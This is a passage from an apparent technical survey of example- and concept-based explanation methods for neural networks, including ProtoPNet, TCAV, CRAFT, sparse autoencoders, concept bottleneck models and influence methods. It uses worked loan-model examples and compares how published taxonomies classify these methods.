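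In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. With ProtoPNet, they accepted 73 per cent of the correct predictions but also 54 per cent of the wrong ones. With ProtoTree, the figures were 66 and 63 per cent. In another task, participants saw explanations for four possible classes and had to pick the correct one. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. When the model was right, participants succeeded 54.5 per cent of the time with ProtoPNet, 33.8 per cent with ProtoTree and 71.2 per cent with GradCAM, a post-hoc heatmap method.

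Participants also rated how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, their ratings had practically no correlation with the model's (0.06). The evidence on ProtoPNet is weaker than Kim and colleagues suggest. They expected a negative correlation and found −0.25 in one study and −0.52 in the other, neither statistically significant. The reported significance levels correspond to only about ten data points, too few to rule out a fairly strong relationship.

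The full explanations were too complicated for the participants, so Kim and colleagues simplified them. They hid ProtoPNet's similarity scores and weights and asked people to make only the last two decisions in a tree with 511 branching points. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that hiding the scores and separating the prototypes by class doesn't reflect how the networks decide. This is a fair criticism of HIVE as a test of the complete explanation. With the scores, participants could have found the model's prediction by simple addition, but they would still have had no easy way to tell whether it was correct.

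Even so, participants valued explanations. On average, they would choose a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones. ProtoPNet lost less accuracy than either figure in Chen and colleagues' bird tests, at most 3.5 points. But since participants also accepted over half of the wrong predictions, their preference is a poor guide to whether explanations are worth the lost accuracy.

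#### Clarifying what a prototype means

Several proposed changes aim to make the matches less ambiguous. Elhadri and colleagues suggest changing one property of the image, such as its colour, and checking whether the prototype still responds. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) had already proposed adding an explanation to each of ProtoPNet's prototypes. ProtoConcepts shows several patches per prototype, which also helps, but viewers still have to work out what the patches have in common.

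ProtoPDebug lets people mark misleading prototypes, then retrains the network with a penalty for learning them again. Elhadri and colleagues warn that such feedback can lower accuracy when a useful feature looks irrelevant to people, and that someone could deliberately give harmful feedback.

Researchers agree less on how to measure whether a prototype consistently means the same thing. One measure, used to evaluate PIP-Net, is "purity", the share of a prototype's matching patches that overlap the same labelled part, such as a beak. Measuring purity requires images with labelled parts, which few datasets have. Elhadri and colleagues report that training the same network again can produce quite different prototypes. A lender that retrained such a model every month might therefore give identical applicants different reasons for the same decision.

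### What prototype networks require

The developer needs control over training, training images with class labels, and a backbone that preserves patch positions. ProtoPNet doesn't need part labels, but the developer has to choose several settings that affect one another, including the number of prototypes per class, the weights of the cluster and separation costs, and separate learning rates for the backbone and the prototypes. According to Elhadri and colleagues, these networks can take longer to train than ordinary ones, train less stably and often predict more slowly. Most also use backbones designed for images of about 224 by 224 pixels, which is far too small for a mammogram with millions of pixels.

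A developer could avoid retraining the backbone by starting from a network that is already trained. ProtoPNet's training usually begins with a short warm-up in which only the prototype layer learns. The developer could keep the backbone frozen after that, project the prototypes and fit the class weights. This would still require class labels and produce a new classifier, which may be less accurate than the original and make different predictions.

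Other methods also keep the original classifier. Carretero and colleagues describe one that splits a trained classification layer into part-prototypes by non-negative matrix factorisation, which expresses data as sums of non-negative components. Another, EPIC, applies a reversible transformation to the channels of the final layer so that each channel is easier to illustrate. Both methods are post-hoc and leave the predictions unchanged. They require white-box access and images to take the examples from, but they should not need new class labels because the classifier has already learned its classes.

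The disadvantage is that a frozen backbone can't learn to separate parts more clearly. If its embeddings mix a bird's wing with the branch behind it, the prototypes may have to show both.

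## Concepts shown through examples: found after training or built in

A prototype in ProtoPNet is one patch of one training photograph, whereas no single example contains all of a concept such as stripes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as something the model computes with, such as a direction among its activations, paired with a human-readable description of what it represents.

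Concepts are only partly example-based explanations. The explanation is a direction or variable, and people usually learn what it means from examples. A person may supply the examples and have a program find the direction, or the program may find the direction first and a person then has to work out what its examples have in common.

### Testing a concept that someone has chosen

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). Suppose a user wants to know whether stripes matter when a classifier predicts "zebra". The user collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, neither of which has to come from the training data. TCAV records the activations that both sets produce at one layer and fits a linear classifier to separate them. The concept activation vector, v, is perpendicular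 to the boundary between the two sets and points towards the striped photographs.

For each zebra photograph, the program then calculates how the zebra score h would change if the activations a moved slightly in that direction:

sensitivity = ∇h(a) · v

The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with a positive sensitivity. Each sensitivity is local, while the score describes the whole class.

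Suppose the lender switches to a network with two activations in one layer, a₁ and a₂, and an approval score of 3a₁ − a₂². A user collects the files of some applicants with stable incomes, and the direction that separates them from random files is v = (0.6, 0.8). The gradient of the score is (3, −2a₂), so the sensitivity along v is 1.8 − 1.6a₂. The table shows five applicants in the approval class.

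| Applicant | a₁ | a₂ | Approval score | Sensitivity to "stable income" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3.00 | +1.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.75 | +1.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 5.75 | +1.0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 5.00 | +0.2 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 2.00 | −4.6 |

Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. The score is high even though the average sensitivity is slightly negative, at −0.12, because TCAV counts only the signs of the sensitivities. In the original loan model, the gradient is θ for everyone, so every concept would score either 0 or 1, however little it mattered.

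Even a random set of photographs produces a direction. In the original loan model, random files would give a score of 1 about half the time and 0 otherwise. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random photographs each time. They keep the concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. This test removed a spurious result in which dots seemed to matter for zebras.

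Passing the test doesn't show that a concept is important. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, an average of 0.53 over 500 runs is enough to pass. The test also can't detect a fault in the concept examples, which stay the same in every run. If all the "stable income" files belong to older applicants, the direction will mix income with age every time. Kim and colleagues saw something similar when they sorted photographs of stripes by their closeness to a "CEO" concept. The top three all showed pinstripes, probably because the CEOs in the examples wore suits.

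The TCAV paper checks the method against a known answer, using four networks trained on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the images. The proportion of correct captions differed for each network. Accuracy on photographs without captions showed how much each network relied on the picture, and the TCAV scores closely followed this accuracy. When 50 people tried to judge from heatmaps whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right 52 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. The match with accuracy is good evidence for the scores, but the study did not test whether participants would do better with TCAV results.

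Researchers also tested TCAV on a model that graded diabetic eye disease and often rated mild cases as moderate. TCAV showed that the model's "mild" grade was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with more serious disease. The doctor who advised the researchers wanted to tell the model to give this sign less weight, but TCAV provides no way to do this.

### Finding concepts without labels

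TCAV can only test concepts that somebody has thought of. According to the review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), methods that discover concepts mostly use clustering or matrix factorisation.

ACE (automatic concept-based explanations) finds concepts by clustering image segments. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) start with about 50 images of one class and cut each into segments at three resolutions to capture textures, parts and whole objects. They enlarge every segment to the network's input size, record the network's activations and use k-means to group similar segments. After removing segments that fit their group badly, they treat each group as a concept and calculate its TCAV score.

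For basketball, the most important concept ACE found was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 of the training images and found a jersey in 48. A list of neighbours can show that basketball pictures share jerseys, balls and indoor courts, but ACE also ranks these by their effect on the prediction.

ACE has several weaknesses. Each segment can belong to only one group, the user has to choose the layer, and the clean-up step discards information. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, address these with a method based on matrix factorisation. They collect the images that the model assigns to a class, including those it gets wrong, and take random crops. If A is the table of the crops' activations, with one row per crop, they look for two smaller tables without negative numbers that make

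A ≈ U × Wᵀ

as accurate as possible. Each column of W is a concept, and each row of U lists how much of every concept a crop contains. A wheel and a police logo can therefore both be present in one crop. To illustrate a concept, the program displays the crops with the most of it. The method requires activations that are never negative, which many image networks have.

CRAFT measures importance by randomly reducing the amount of each concept and running the rest of the network on the result. A concept's total Sobol index is the share of the output's variance that would remain, on average, if every other concept stayed fixed. If the score for "police van" is 3 × wheel + 1 × logo, and an image contains one unit of each, the indices are 0.9 and 0.1, because variance grows with the square of the weight. TCAV would give both concepts a score of 1.

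CRAFT also uses the same table W to explain single predictions. For a new image, the program finds the amounts of the known concepts that best reproduce the image's activations, then traces each amount back to a region of the image. In one case, a network labelled an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". CRAFT highlighted the ground as "dirt", which is common in images of the "shovel" class, and the spacesuit's trousers as "ski pants", which people often wear to shovel snow.

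When a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT splits it into narrower ones by taking the 10 per cent of crops that contain the most of it and factorising their activations again at an earlier layer. People shown a crop from a narrower concept thought it fitted better there than in the original about 75 per cent of the time.

Fel and colleagues also tested whether explanations helped people predict a classifier's decisions on new images. The table gives participants' accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who saw no explanations, so 1 means no benefit.

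| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Two kinds of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM heatmaps | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and their locations | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

CRAFT helped a great deal with the first task, in which the classifier was biased. Its lead on leaves was small, since two other heatmap methods scored 1.13. No method helped on foxes.

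#### Sparse autoencoders

ACE and CRAFT usually describe one class at a time. A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts across everything a network processes, and researchers often use it on language models. It is a small second network that learns to rebuild the first network's embeddings from a large set of directions, called features, while using only a few for each input. A typical version minimises

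‖h − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ,

where h is the embedding, dᵢ a direction of length 1 and fᵢ its activation, which can't be negative. Take an embedding of (3, 4) and three available directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the embedding exactly from 3 of the first and 4 of the second, at a penalty of 7λ, or from 5 of the third alone, at a penalty of 5λ. It prefers the single feature. A person or a language model then names that feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

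Madsen and colleagues mention features for the Golden Gate Bridge, emotional states and safety-relevant behaviours, but report that autoencoders trained from different random starts find different sets of features. The small example suggests why this can happen, since the other two directions would have rebuilt the embedding just as accurately without the third. A feature found in one run may therefore not be a unit that the model itself uses.

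Madsen and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues, in which random baselines matched fully trained autoencoders on two common tests. One tests whether a few features are enough to detect a known property, and the other whether changing features changes the model's behaviour as intended. Good results on these tests are therefore weak evidence that training found the model's real concepts, though some discovered features may still be meaningful. Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which builds concepts into models instead, so they have an interest in the comparison.

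### Predicting the concepts first

A concept bottleneck model predicts concepts from the input and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built one to grade arthritis from knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowed joints. They built another to identify 200 bird species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. Both required training images labelled for every concept.

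They trained the two parts in three ways. The independent version learns to predict the label from the true concepts, while the sequential version learns from the concepts that the finished first part predicts. The joint version trains both parts together to minimise

label loss + λ × concept loss,

so a small λ lets the model adjust the concepts to suit the label.

| Model | Error in arthritis grade (scale 0–3) | Birds misidentified |
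|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |

The bottleneck lowered accuracy on birds but not on X-rays. It represented the concepts much better than the ordinary network did. When Koh and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read the bird attributes from the ordinary network's activations, 9.3 per cent of the readings were wrong, compared with about 3 per cent for the bottleneck models. A method like TCAV, used on an ordinary network, may therefore be testing a poor version of the concept.

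The bottleneck models also depended less on backgrounds. In one experiment, each species appeared against one type of scenery during training and a different type during testing. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7 per cent of the birds and the joint model 48.2 per cent.

The main practical advantage of building concepts in is that a user can correct their predicted values. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can change the value for bone spurs, and the model recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted values with the recorded ones. Correcting two concepts reduced the error in the arthritis grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

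The bird results are less realistic because each correction also supplied information about the species. The researchers had used a majority vote to give every bird of a species the same attributes. They acknowledge that these results are optimistic.

Replacing predicted concepts with their true values can also increase the error. This happened to a small degree in the joint X-ray model with λ = 0.01, because its concepts had drifted so far from their intended meanings.

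### When a concept carries more than its name

This drift is related to leakage, in which a concept's predicted value contains information that the concept does not. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) explains that leakage arises when the label predictor receives "soft" values, such as probabilities, instead of a yes or no.

Suppose the lender's bottleneck has the concept "stable income". For applicants with a stable income, it outputs 0.9 if they will repay and 0.7 if they won't. Both values round to "yes", so the concept predictions are perfectly accurate. But the label predictor can approve everyone above 0.8, using a distinction unrelated to whether income is stable. If a loan officer then confirms that an applicant with 0.7 has a stable income and changes the value to 1, the model switches from rejecting to approving an applicant who won't repay.

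*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" and uses it to predict "male". Leakage like this does not lower accuracy, so developers can easily miss it.

Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 removes the information hidden in the decimals, but it also discards legitimate uncertainty. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that these "hard" models started with much lower accuracy and improved slowly when only a few concepts were corrected, while models trained with a penalty on excess information improved steadily with each correction.

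Other designs make leakage more likely. A concept embedding model represents each concept with a vector instead of one number to improve accuracy. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that these vectors can carry more unintended information. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scored the extra information each concept carried about the label at 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck and 0.098 for a concept embedding model, though each figure comes from a single training run.

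A third design, ECBM, scored only 0.002 on the same measure, but that is because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so its concepts don't need to carry hidden information. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes several other models with a bypass around the bottleneck. Adding a bypass can keep accuracy high when the list of concepts is incomplete, but the concepts then explain only part of the prediction.

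*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) argues that a model which uses its bottleneck should improve when someone corrects the concepts and get worse when someone deliberately enters wrong ones, so a good test is to try both. If neither change has much effect, the prediction probably depends on something else. Numerical measures of leakage are less settled. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) validated their measure mainly on synthetic data and found that its stability depended on the classifier used to estimate it.

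### Reducing the need for labels

Labelling 112 attributes on thousands of photographs takes a lot of work, but good concepts can reduce the amount of training data a model needs. Koh and colleagues' sequential X-ray model matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the training data. *From Task Supervision to Natural-Language Rules through Global Explanation Spaces* (2026) describes ways to avoid much of the labelling. Post-hoc concept bottlenecks add concepts to the representations of an already trained network. Label-free bottlenecks rely less on human annotation. LaBo uses a language model to generate candidate concepts, then selects a varied set that separates the classes well.

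Madsen and colleagues automated the labelling for a whole language model. They had a language model tag millions of passages, grouped nearly 14 million different tags by meaning, and merged the groups into 33,732 concepts. They then trained a smaller model to label the rest of the training text. A language model acting as judge rated the smaller model's labels less relevant than the original concept labels, with averages of 2.94 and 3.50 on a five-point scale.

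The result was Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. It has a concept layer just before the output, so the score of every possible next token is an exact sum:

score = contributions of the concepts + residual

A user can strengthen or suppress a concept by changing its contribution, without retraining. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the layer contains about 33,000 "known" concepts with labels and about 100,000 "discovered" ones that the model learned by itself. Together they supplied over 84 per cent of the contributions on held-out text. Because this figure includes the discovered concepts, it does not measure how much of the model's reasoning a person could read from labels. Removing the residual bypass had little effect on several benchmarks.

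Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In their smaller experiments, adding concepts reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. These results are strong evidence that built-in concepts are practical for a language model of this size.

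#### Tracing outputs to training data

Steerling-8B also links its outputs to training data by comparing its internal representation of the output with those of the training passages and returning the closest passages. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* describes this as tracing an output to the "specific training documents that shaped it". Madsen and colleagues are more careful in a later paper, where they explain that the method measures similarity, not causation, and that they make no claim about influence.

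The paper's description is correct, because this is a nearest-neighbour search on embeddings. The nearest case need not be the most influential, as with D and C in the loan data. To learn whether a passage affected one of Steerling's answers, a developer would still need an influence method or a second training run.

### What the methods require

All the post-hoc methods in the table require white-box access, but none needs the original training set. The user can supply other suitable inputs.

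| Method | Concept labels | Access and other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV | A set of examples for each concept; 30 images were sometimes enough | Activations, gradients, random examples and inputs from the class |
| ACE | None | Activations, gradients and images of the class |
| CRAFT | None | Non-negative activations, the ability to run the network from changed activations, and images the model assigns to the class |
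| Sparse autoencoder | None for discovery; someone has to name the features | Activations for a large number of inputs, and computing power to train the autoencoder |
| Concept bottleneck | Labels for every concept on the training cases | Control of the model's design and training |
| Post-hoc concept bottleneck | Fewer, or taken from another source | A trained network's embeddings, and training for the new layers |
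| Steerling-8B | Generated automatically | Control of training from the start, and a labelled text collection |

### Naming a concept from its examples

When a method discovers concepts, someone still has to say what they are. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, note that a concept found without labels can be important to the model but make no sense to people. People may also misname a concept that seems clear.

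In Ghorbani and colleagues' experiments, 30 participants recognised groups of image segments more reliably than they agreed on names for them. Given six segments, participants picked the one that didn't belong 99 per cent of the time. When they had to describe a concept in one word, only 56 per cent on average chose the most common word or a synonym. For one set of segments, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". If someone turned away from the camera, a model that responds to faces would behave quite differently from one that responds to people.

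The examples that activate a feature most strongly can be particularly misleading. Suppose a feature in the lender's network is active on the files of 1,000 applicants, of whom 40 are teachers and the rest are nurses, clerks and drivers on fixed salaries. If the ten files with the strongest activation all belong to teachers, "teacher" will seem the obvious name for the feature, though it is wrong for 96 per cent of the files. Suppressing the feature to stop the model favouring teachers would also affect the other 960 applicants.

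Looking at weaker examples as well would reveal this mistake. Madsen and colleagues checked their groups of tags in a similar way, sampling from the centre, from the edge and at random. About 17,000 of the 80,000 groups failed.

They also tested the names on people. For each of 100 concepts, annotators saw only the words that were unusually common in passages with that concept and tried to name the concept. The annotators found a recognisable concept in 55 per cent of their responses, a borderline one in 27 per cent and no coherent one in 17 per cent. In a second test, covering 34 concepts, other people rated the automatically generated names at least as highly as those written by annotators.

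Both tests compare a name with the text that received the label, and the researchers wrote the names before training Steerling-8B. The tests can't show whether the variable inside the model has the same meaning. Madsen and colleagues themselves describe a variable called "sports" that also carries information about gender. Its examples would all be about sport, and its contribution to the output would be calculated correctly, but a user who suppressed it would also remove some of the model's information about gender.

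## Where the categories overlap and classifications disagree

Published surveys often give the same method different labels. The table below compares how four schemes classify five of the methods covered so far. One scheme comes from Poché and colleagues' survey, and the other three come from the following papers. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) presents a taxonomy together with IBM's software library AI Explainability 360. *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard, 2021) criticises existing taxonomies and proposes a new one. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) classifies explanations for every stage of a project, from checking the data to judging the finished model.

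| Method | Poché and colleagues | Søgaard | Arya and colleagues | Paterakis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Local and global; post-hoc | Local | Local; post-hoc | Example-based; post-hoc |
| TracIn | Local; intrinsic | Global | Not named | Not named |
| Representer points | Local; intrinsic | Global | Not named | Not named |
| TCAV | Global; post-hoc | Global | Explains data | Global; post-hoc |
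| ProtoDash | Explains data | Not named | Local and post-hoc in the taxonomy; explains data in the software | Not named, but prototypes in general are example-based and post-hoc |

Paterakis and colleagues give a scope only to methods that score features or concepts. "Example-based" is a separate group beside "local" and "global", so influential instances have no scope. The paper does not keep these groups fully separate. It classifies anchors, which are if-then rules that keep a prediction fixed, as example-based in the taxonomy but as local in its list of questions that users ask. Influence functions also appear a second time, as a way to find mislabelled data.

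Arya and colleagues group TCAV with methods that learn high-level features of a dataset. This is hard to defend, because TCAV derives both the concept direction and the sensitivities from a trained network. Most of the other conflicts in the table have better reasons.

### Two meanings of "post-hoc"

Søgaard reviewed ten taxonomies and found every one redundant, incomplete or inconsistent. One of them sorts explanations into examples, attribution, hidden semantics and rules. Examples and rules are forms an explanation can take, but hidden semantics are part of the model, so a single method can belong to more than one group.

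Six methods appeared in more than one taxonomy, and the taxonomies disagreed about four of them: influence functions, TCAV, and the feature-scoring methods LIME and LRP. Six methods are too few to estimate how common such conflicts are, and some of the conflicts are mild. For example, most of the taxonomies classified LIME as local, but one classified it as both local and global.

Søgaard's more serious objection concerns timing. He argues that "post-hoc" means after inference for a local method but after training for a global one, because a global method has a training phase of its own. A taxonomy that combines timing with scope therefore uses "post-hoc" in two different senses.

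Both meanings of "post-hoc" are still in use. *Enhancing ML Model Interpretability* (2025) defines post-hoc explanations as those that come after the model has made a prediction. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) defines them as those produced by a separate procedure applied to a trained model. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence in breast cancer detection and risk prediction* (2024) combines the two by placing the explanations after "the training and inference processes".

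TracIn is hard to classify under any of these definitions. A lender would calculate its scores after training and after the decision, but from checkpoints saved during training. Søgaard uses TracIn as his real example of a method between the categories. His hypothetical example is a probing classifier, a small model that predicts a property from a network's activations, trained alongside the network during its last epoch. He concludes that timing is a continuum, which makes a yes-or-no label hard to apply.

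We can fix the double meaning of "post-hoc" by asking whether each method, local or global, requires preparation before or during training. By this test, influence functions and TCAV are post-hoc, but TracIn is not, because it uses checkpoints saved during training. The distinction is still a matter of degree, since every developer saves at least the final checkpoint.

### Søgaard's rule for scope

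Søgaard drops the timing distinction and redefines scope. In his taxonomy, a method is global if it contains an "inductive function", a step that fits parameters by minimising an objective over the model and a sample of data. Global methods typically need a representative sample. All other methods are local, whether their output describes one prediction or the whole model.

TCAV is global by Søgaard's definition because it fits a linear classifier to the concept examples. Poché and colleagues also call TCAV global, but they define a global method as one that gives insight into the model's general behaviour. TCAV's sensitivity for a single zebra photograph would therefore be global by Søgaard's definition but local by theirs.

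The rule does not fit well with the rest of Søgaard's paper. When criticising one taxonomy, he states that explanations by training instances are "necessarily local" and challenges readers to name a global one. But his own list of global methods includes two such methods, representer points and TracIn.

The list classifies representer points according to the rule, and the general statement is wrong about them. The method relies on a last layer fitted to the training data with a penalty, and it explains predictions by training instances. TracIn, however, fits nothing. It multiplies gradients at checkpoints that already exist, so the rule should make it local. Counting the original training run as the fitting step would make every method that explains a trained model global.

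Influence functions, which Søgaard lists as local, can fall on either side. To estimate C's influence on the applicant in the loan model, a program first divides the applicant's gradient by the total curvature: 1.2 / 56 = 0.0214. It could get the same number by searching for the t that minimises

28t² − 1.2t.

Koh and Liang describe a version of this search for models whose Hessian is too large to invert. The search's objective depends on the model and all the training data, so a program that searches contains an inductive function and one that divides doesn't. Both programs multiply 0.0214 by C's gradient and report an influence of 0.058, so it would be odd for the explanation's scope to depend on which one the lender uses.

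Søgaard's second distinction has similar problems. It separates "forward" methods from "backward" ones, which send gradients or similar signals back through the network. He classifies influence functions as forward methods, although they depend on gradients. Moving them to the backward group would contradict his observation that local backward methods always score input features.

He also argues that methods in different categories of his classification cannot be equivalent. But in the one-parameter loan model, TracIn calculated from the final checkpoint alone gives the same ranking as influence functions when both explain the same output.

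The rule reflects a real risk that anything fitted to a model may fit it badly. Søgaard goes further and concludes that only global methods can be unfaithful, because local methods only read off quantities that people may then misinterpret. This distinction doesn't help someone using influence functions on a deep network, where a correctly calculated score can still poorly predict the effect of retraining.

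### Why the labels differ

#### The output and the data behind it

An influence score can describe one prediction even though the program searched every training case to find the highest scores. People who classify the method by its output will call it local, but those who classify it by the data it needs may call it global.

Poché and colleagues generally classify methods as local or global by their output, but not consistently. They label TracIn local and Feldman and Zhang's downsampling global, although both can score all the training cases for a single query. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020), which introduced TracIn, recommends it both for explaining single predictions and for finding mislabelled examples.

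The output can also be less specific than it looks. Poché and colleagues report that Sui and colleagues object that representer points explain a class more than an individual prediction. The objection is plausible because each training case has a fixed weight, and only its similarity to the query in the last layer changes between queries. If a network gives all its approved applicants similar embeddings, they will receive much the same list of training cases.

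#### Scores that can be added up

*Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) classifies SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, as both local and global, and notes that averaging local results can give a better idea of the whole model. Søgaard replies that the results of any local method can be averaged, so calling a method "both" for this reason doesn't distinguish it from other local methods.

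If influence functions count as global because their values can be summed, so does TracIn. TCAV's score for a class is also built from local sensitivities. The sum still has to be judged as an explanation in its own right, because a training example may raise one applicant's score and lower another's, and these effects can cancel out.

#### One algorithm with different inputs

ProtoDash chooses cases from one set to represent another, called the target. Suppose it chooses from the six loans, using x alone and a Gaussian kernel with γ = 0.5. With all six loans as the target, it picks B and E, which summarise the data. With only the new applicant as the target, it picks D (weight 0.85) and E (weight 0.21) as similar cases. If the kernel also treats loans with different model decisions as completely unlike, B and E summarise the model's decisions. All three versions use the same algorithm, but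 only the last uses the model.

This explains all the ProtoDash entries in the table. Poché and colleagues had the data summary in mind. Arya and colleagues describe both uses, one reflected in their taxonomy and the other in their software. In their lending example, a loan officer uses ProtoDash to find approved applicants who resemble Alice, another approved applicant. That explanation is local and involves the decisions as well as the data.

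Changing a method's inputs can also change its timing. The version of TracIn that Zhang and colleagues used is post-hoc because it relies on only the final checkpoint and so needs no preparation.

#### Three meanings of "intrinsic"

Sources disagree about what "intrinsic" means. Poché and colleagues classify TracIn as intrinsic because its checkpoints must be saved during training. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* defines an intrinsic explanation as part of the model's own computation. The thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) applies the word to any method that examines the model's inner workings, so it allows for a "post-hoc intrinsic method".

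| Meaning of "intrinsic" | Influence functions | TracIn | ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requires preparation before or during training | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is part of how the model makes predictions | No | No | Yes |
| Uses the model's inner workings | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Representer points do not quite fit Poché and colleagues' own definition of intrinsic methods as ones that leave the model's final state unchanged, because the penalty on the last layer changes it, as it did in the loan model. But many developers already penalise large weights to improve accuracy. If their penalty is suitable, the method needs no special preparation and could count as post-hoc.

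#### Retraining after deployment

Poché and colleagues also classify downsampling as intrinsic, but it requires no checkpoints. A lender could therefore start it years after deployment, when a customer complains about a decision.

It seems clearer to classify retraining as post-hoc and list the training procedure as a requirement. One could call keeping the data, code and settings preparation, but a search for similar cases also requires stored data, and every scheme treats that search as post-hoc.

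A classification can also obscure a method's requirements. *Understanding AI from the Inside* places datamodels under "gradient-based attribution", although fitting a datamodel requires only the outputs of retrained models.

### Overlapping categories and separate entries

*A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) examined eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 and found many of the same conflicts. Some of the papers sort methods by how they work, some by what they produce, and some by dimensions such as scope and timing. The rest mix these approaches.

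In many of these conflicts, both classifications are reasonable. One paper calls TCAV a "concept model" because it tests concepts, while another calls it a "meta-explanation", an explanation built from others, and TCAV does combine many local sensitivities. Other conflicts are harder to reconcile. Two papers separate methods that perturb the input from those that use gradients or the network's structure, but one puts DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, two feature-scoring methods, in the first group and the other puts them in the second.

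Speith argues that categories can be useful even if they overlap, as long as authors say that they do. Diagrams that draw categories side by side tend to suggest that each method belongs in only one. He proposes a combined taxonomy that describes a method separately by stage, scope, functioning, result and other dimensions, some of which allow several values. He also suggests a searchable database of methods classified this way.

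Søgaard wants a taxonomy that lets him prove results about whole classes of methods, which would be difficult if the categories overlapped. But influence functions and TracIn are already exceptions to some of his general results, so Speith's more modest aim seems better for example-based methods.

Overlapping labels can become too vague to be useful. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Software Development Lifecycle* (2025) describes example-based explanations as a family that is "local or global" and "model-agnostic or model specific". This description is accurate but rules out no method. The next table is more informative because it classifies each method separately and shows what each value depends on.

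| Entry | TracIn with checkpoints | Representer points | ProtoDash |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the output describes | One query, or the dataset if scores are summed | One query, possibly little more than its class | The target: a dataset, a model's decisions or one query |
| Data consulted | All training cases being scored | All training cases | The candidates and the target |
| Fitted for the explanation | Nothing | The last layer, if training did not include the penalty | The prototype weights |
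| Needed from training | Checkpoints and learning rates | A penalty on the last layer | Nothing |
| Effect on the model | None | The penalty changes the weights | None |
| When the calculation can run | After training | After training | At any time for data; after training for a model |
| Access | Gradients and labelled training data | Embeddings, the slope of the loss and labelled training data | Data, plus predictions or embeddings to explain a model |

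TracIn runs after training but needs records from it, so listing timing and requirements separately avoids having to label it either "post-hoc" or "intrinsic". The separate entries also show why Søgaard's rule and his list disagree, since TracIn uses all the training data without fitting anything to it.

The entries for representer points reduce the disagreement about timing to whether a particular model's training included the penalty. For ProtoDash, anyone filling in the table has to name the target, which determines whether a given use is local and whether it involves the model.

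Some entries still require judgement. An outsider might download a model whose developer had published its checkpoints for some other reason, which would meet TracIn's requirements although nobody had planned for an explanation. It is therefore safer to record what must exist than who prepared it. The list of entries also has no natural end. Speith mentions a scheme by Sokol and Flach with more than 30 dimensions and warns that such detail defeats the purpose of an overview.

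Even seven entries leave out differences that matter to users. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* points out that influence functions can, with additional computation, identify which part of a training text was influential, whereas TracIn and representer points cannot. None of the four schemes compared here includes this distinction.

A complete description of a method does not establish what its scores mean. In the loan model, F counts in favour of the approval in TracIn's total over two checkpoints, but the applicant's score rises when the lender retrains without F. This conflict would not make any entry in the TracIn column incorrect.

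## Choosing a method by question, access and audience

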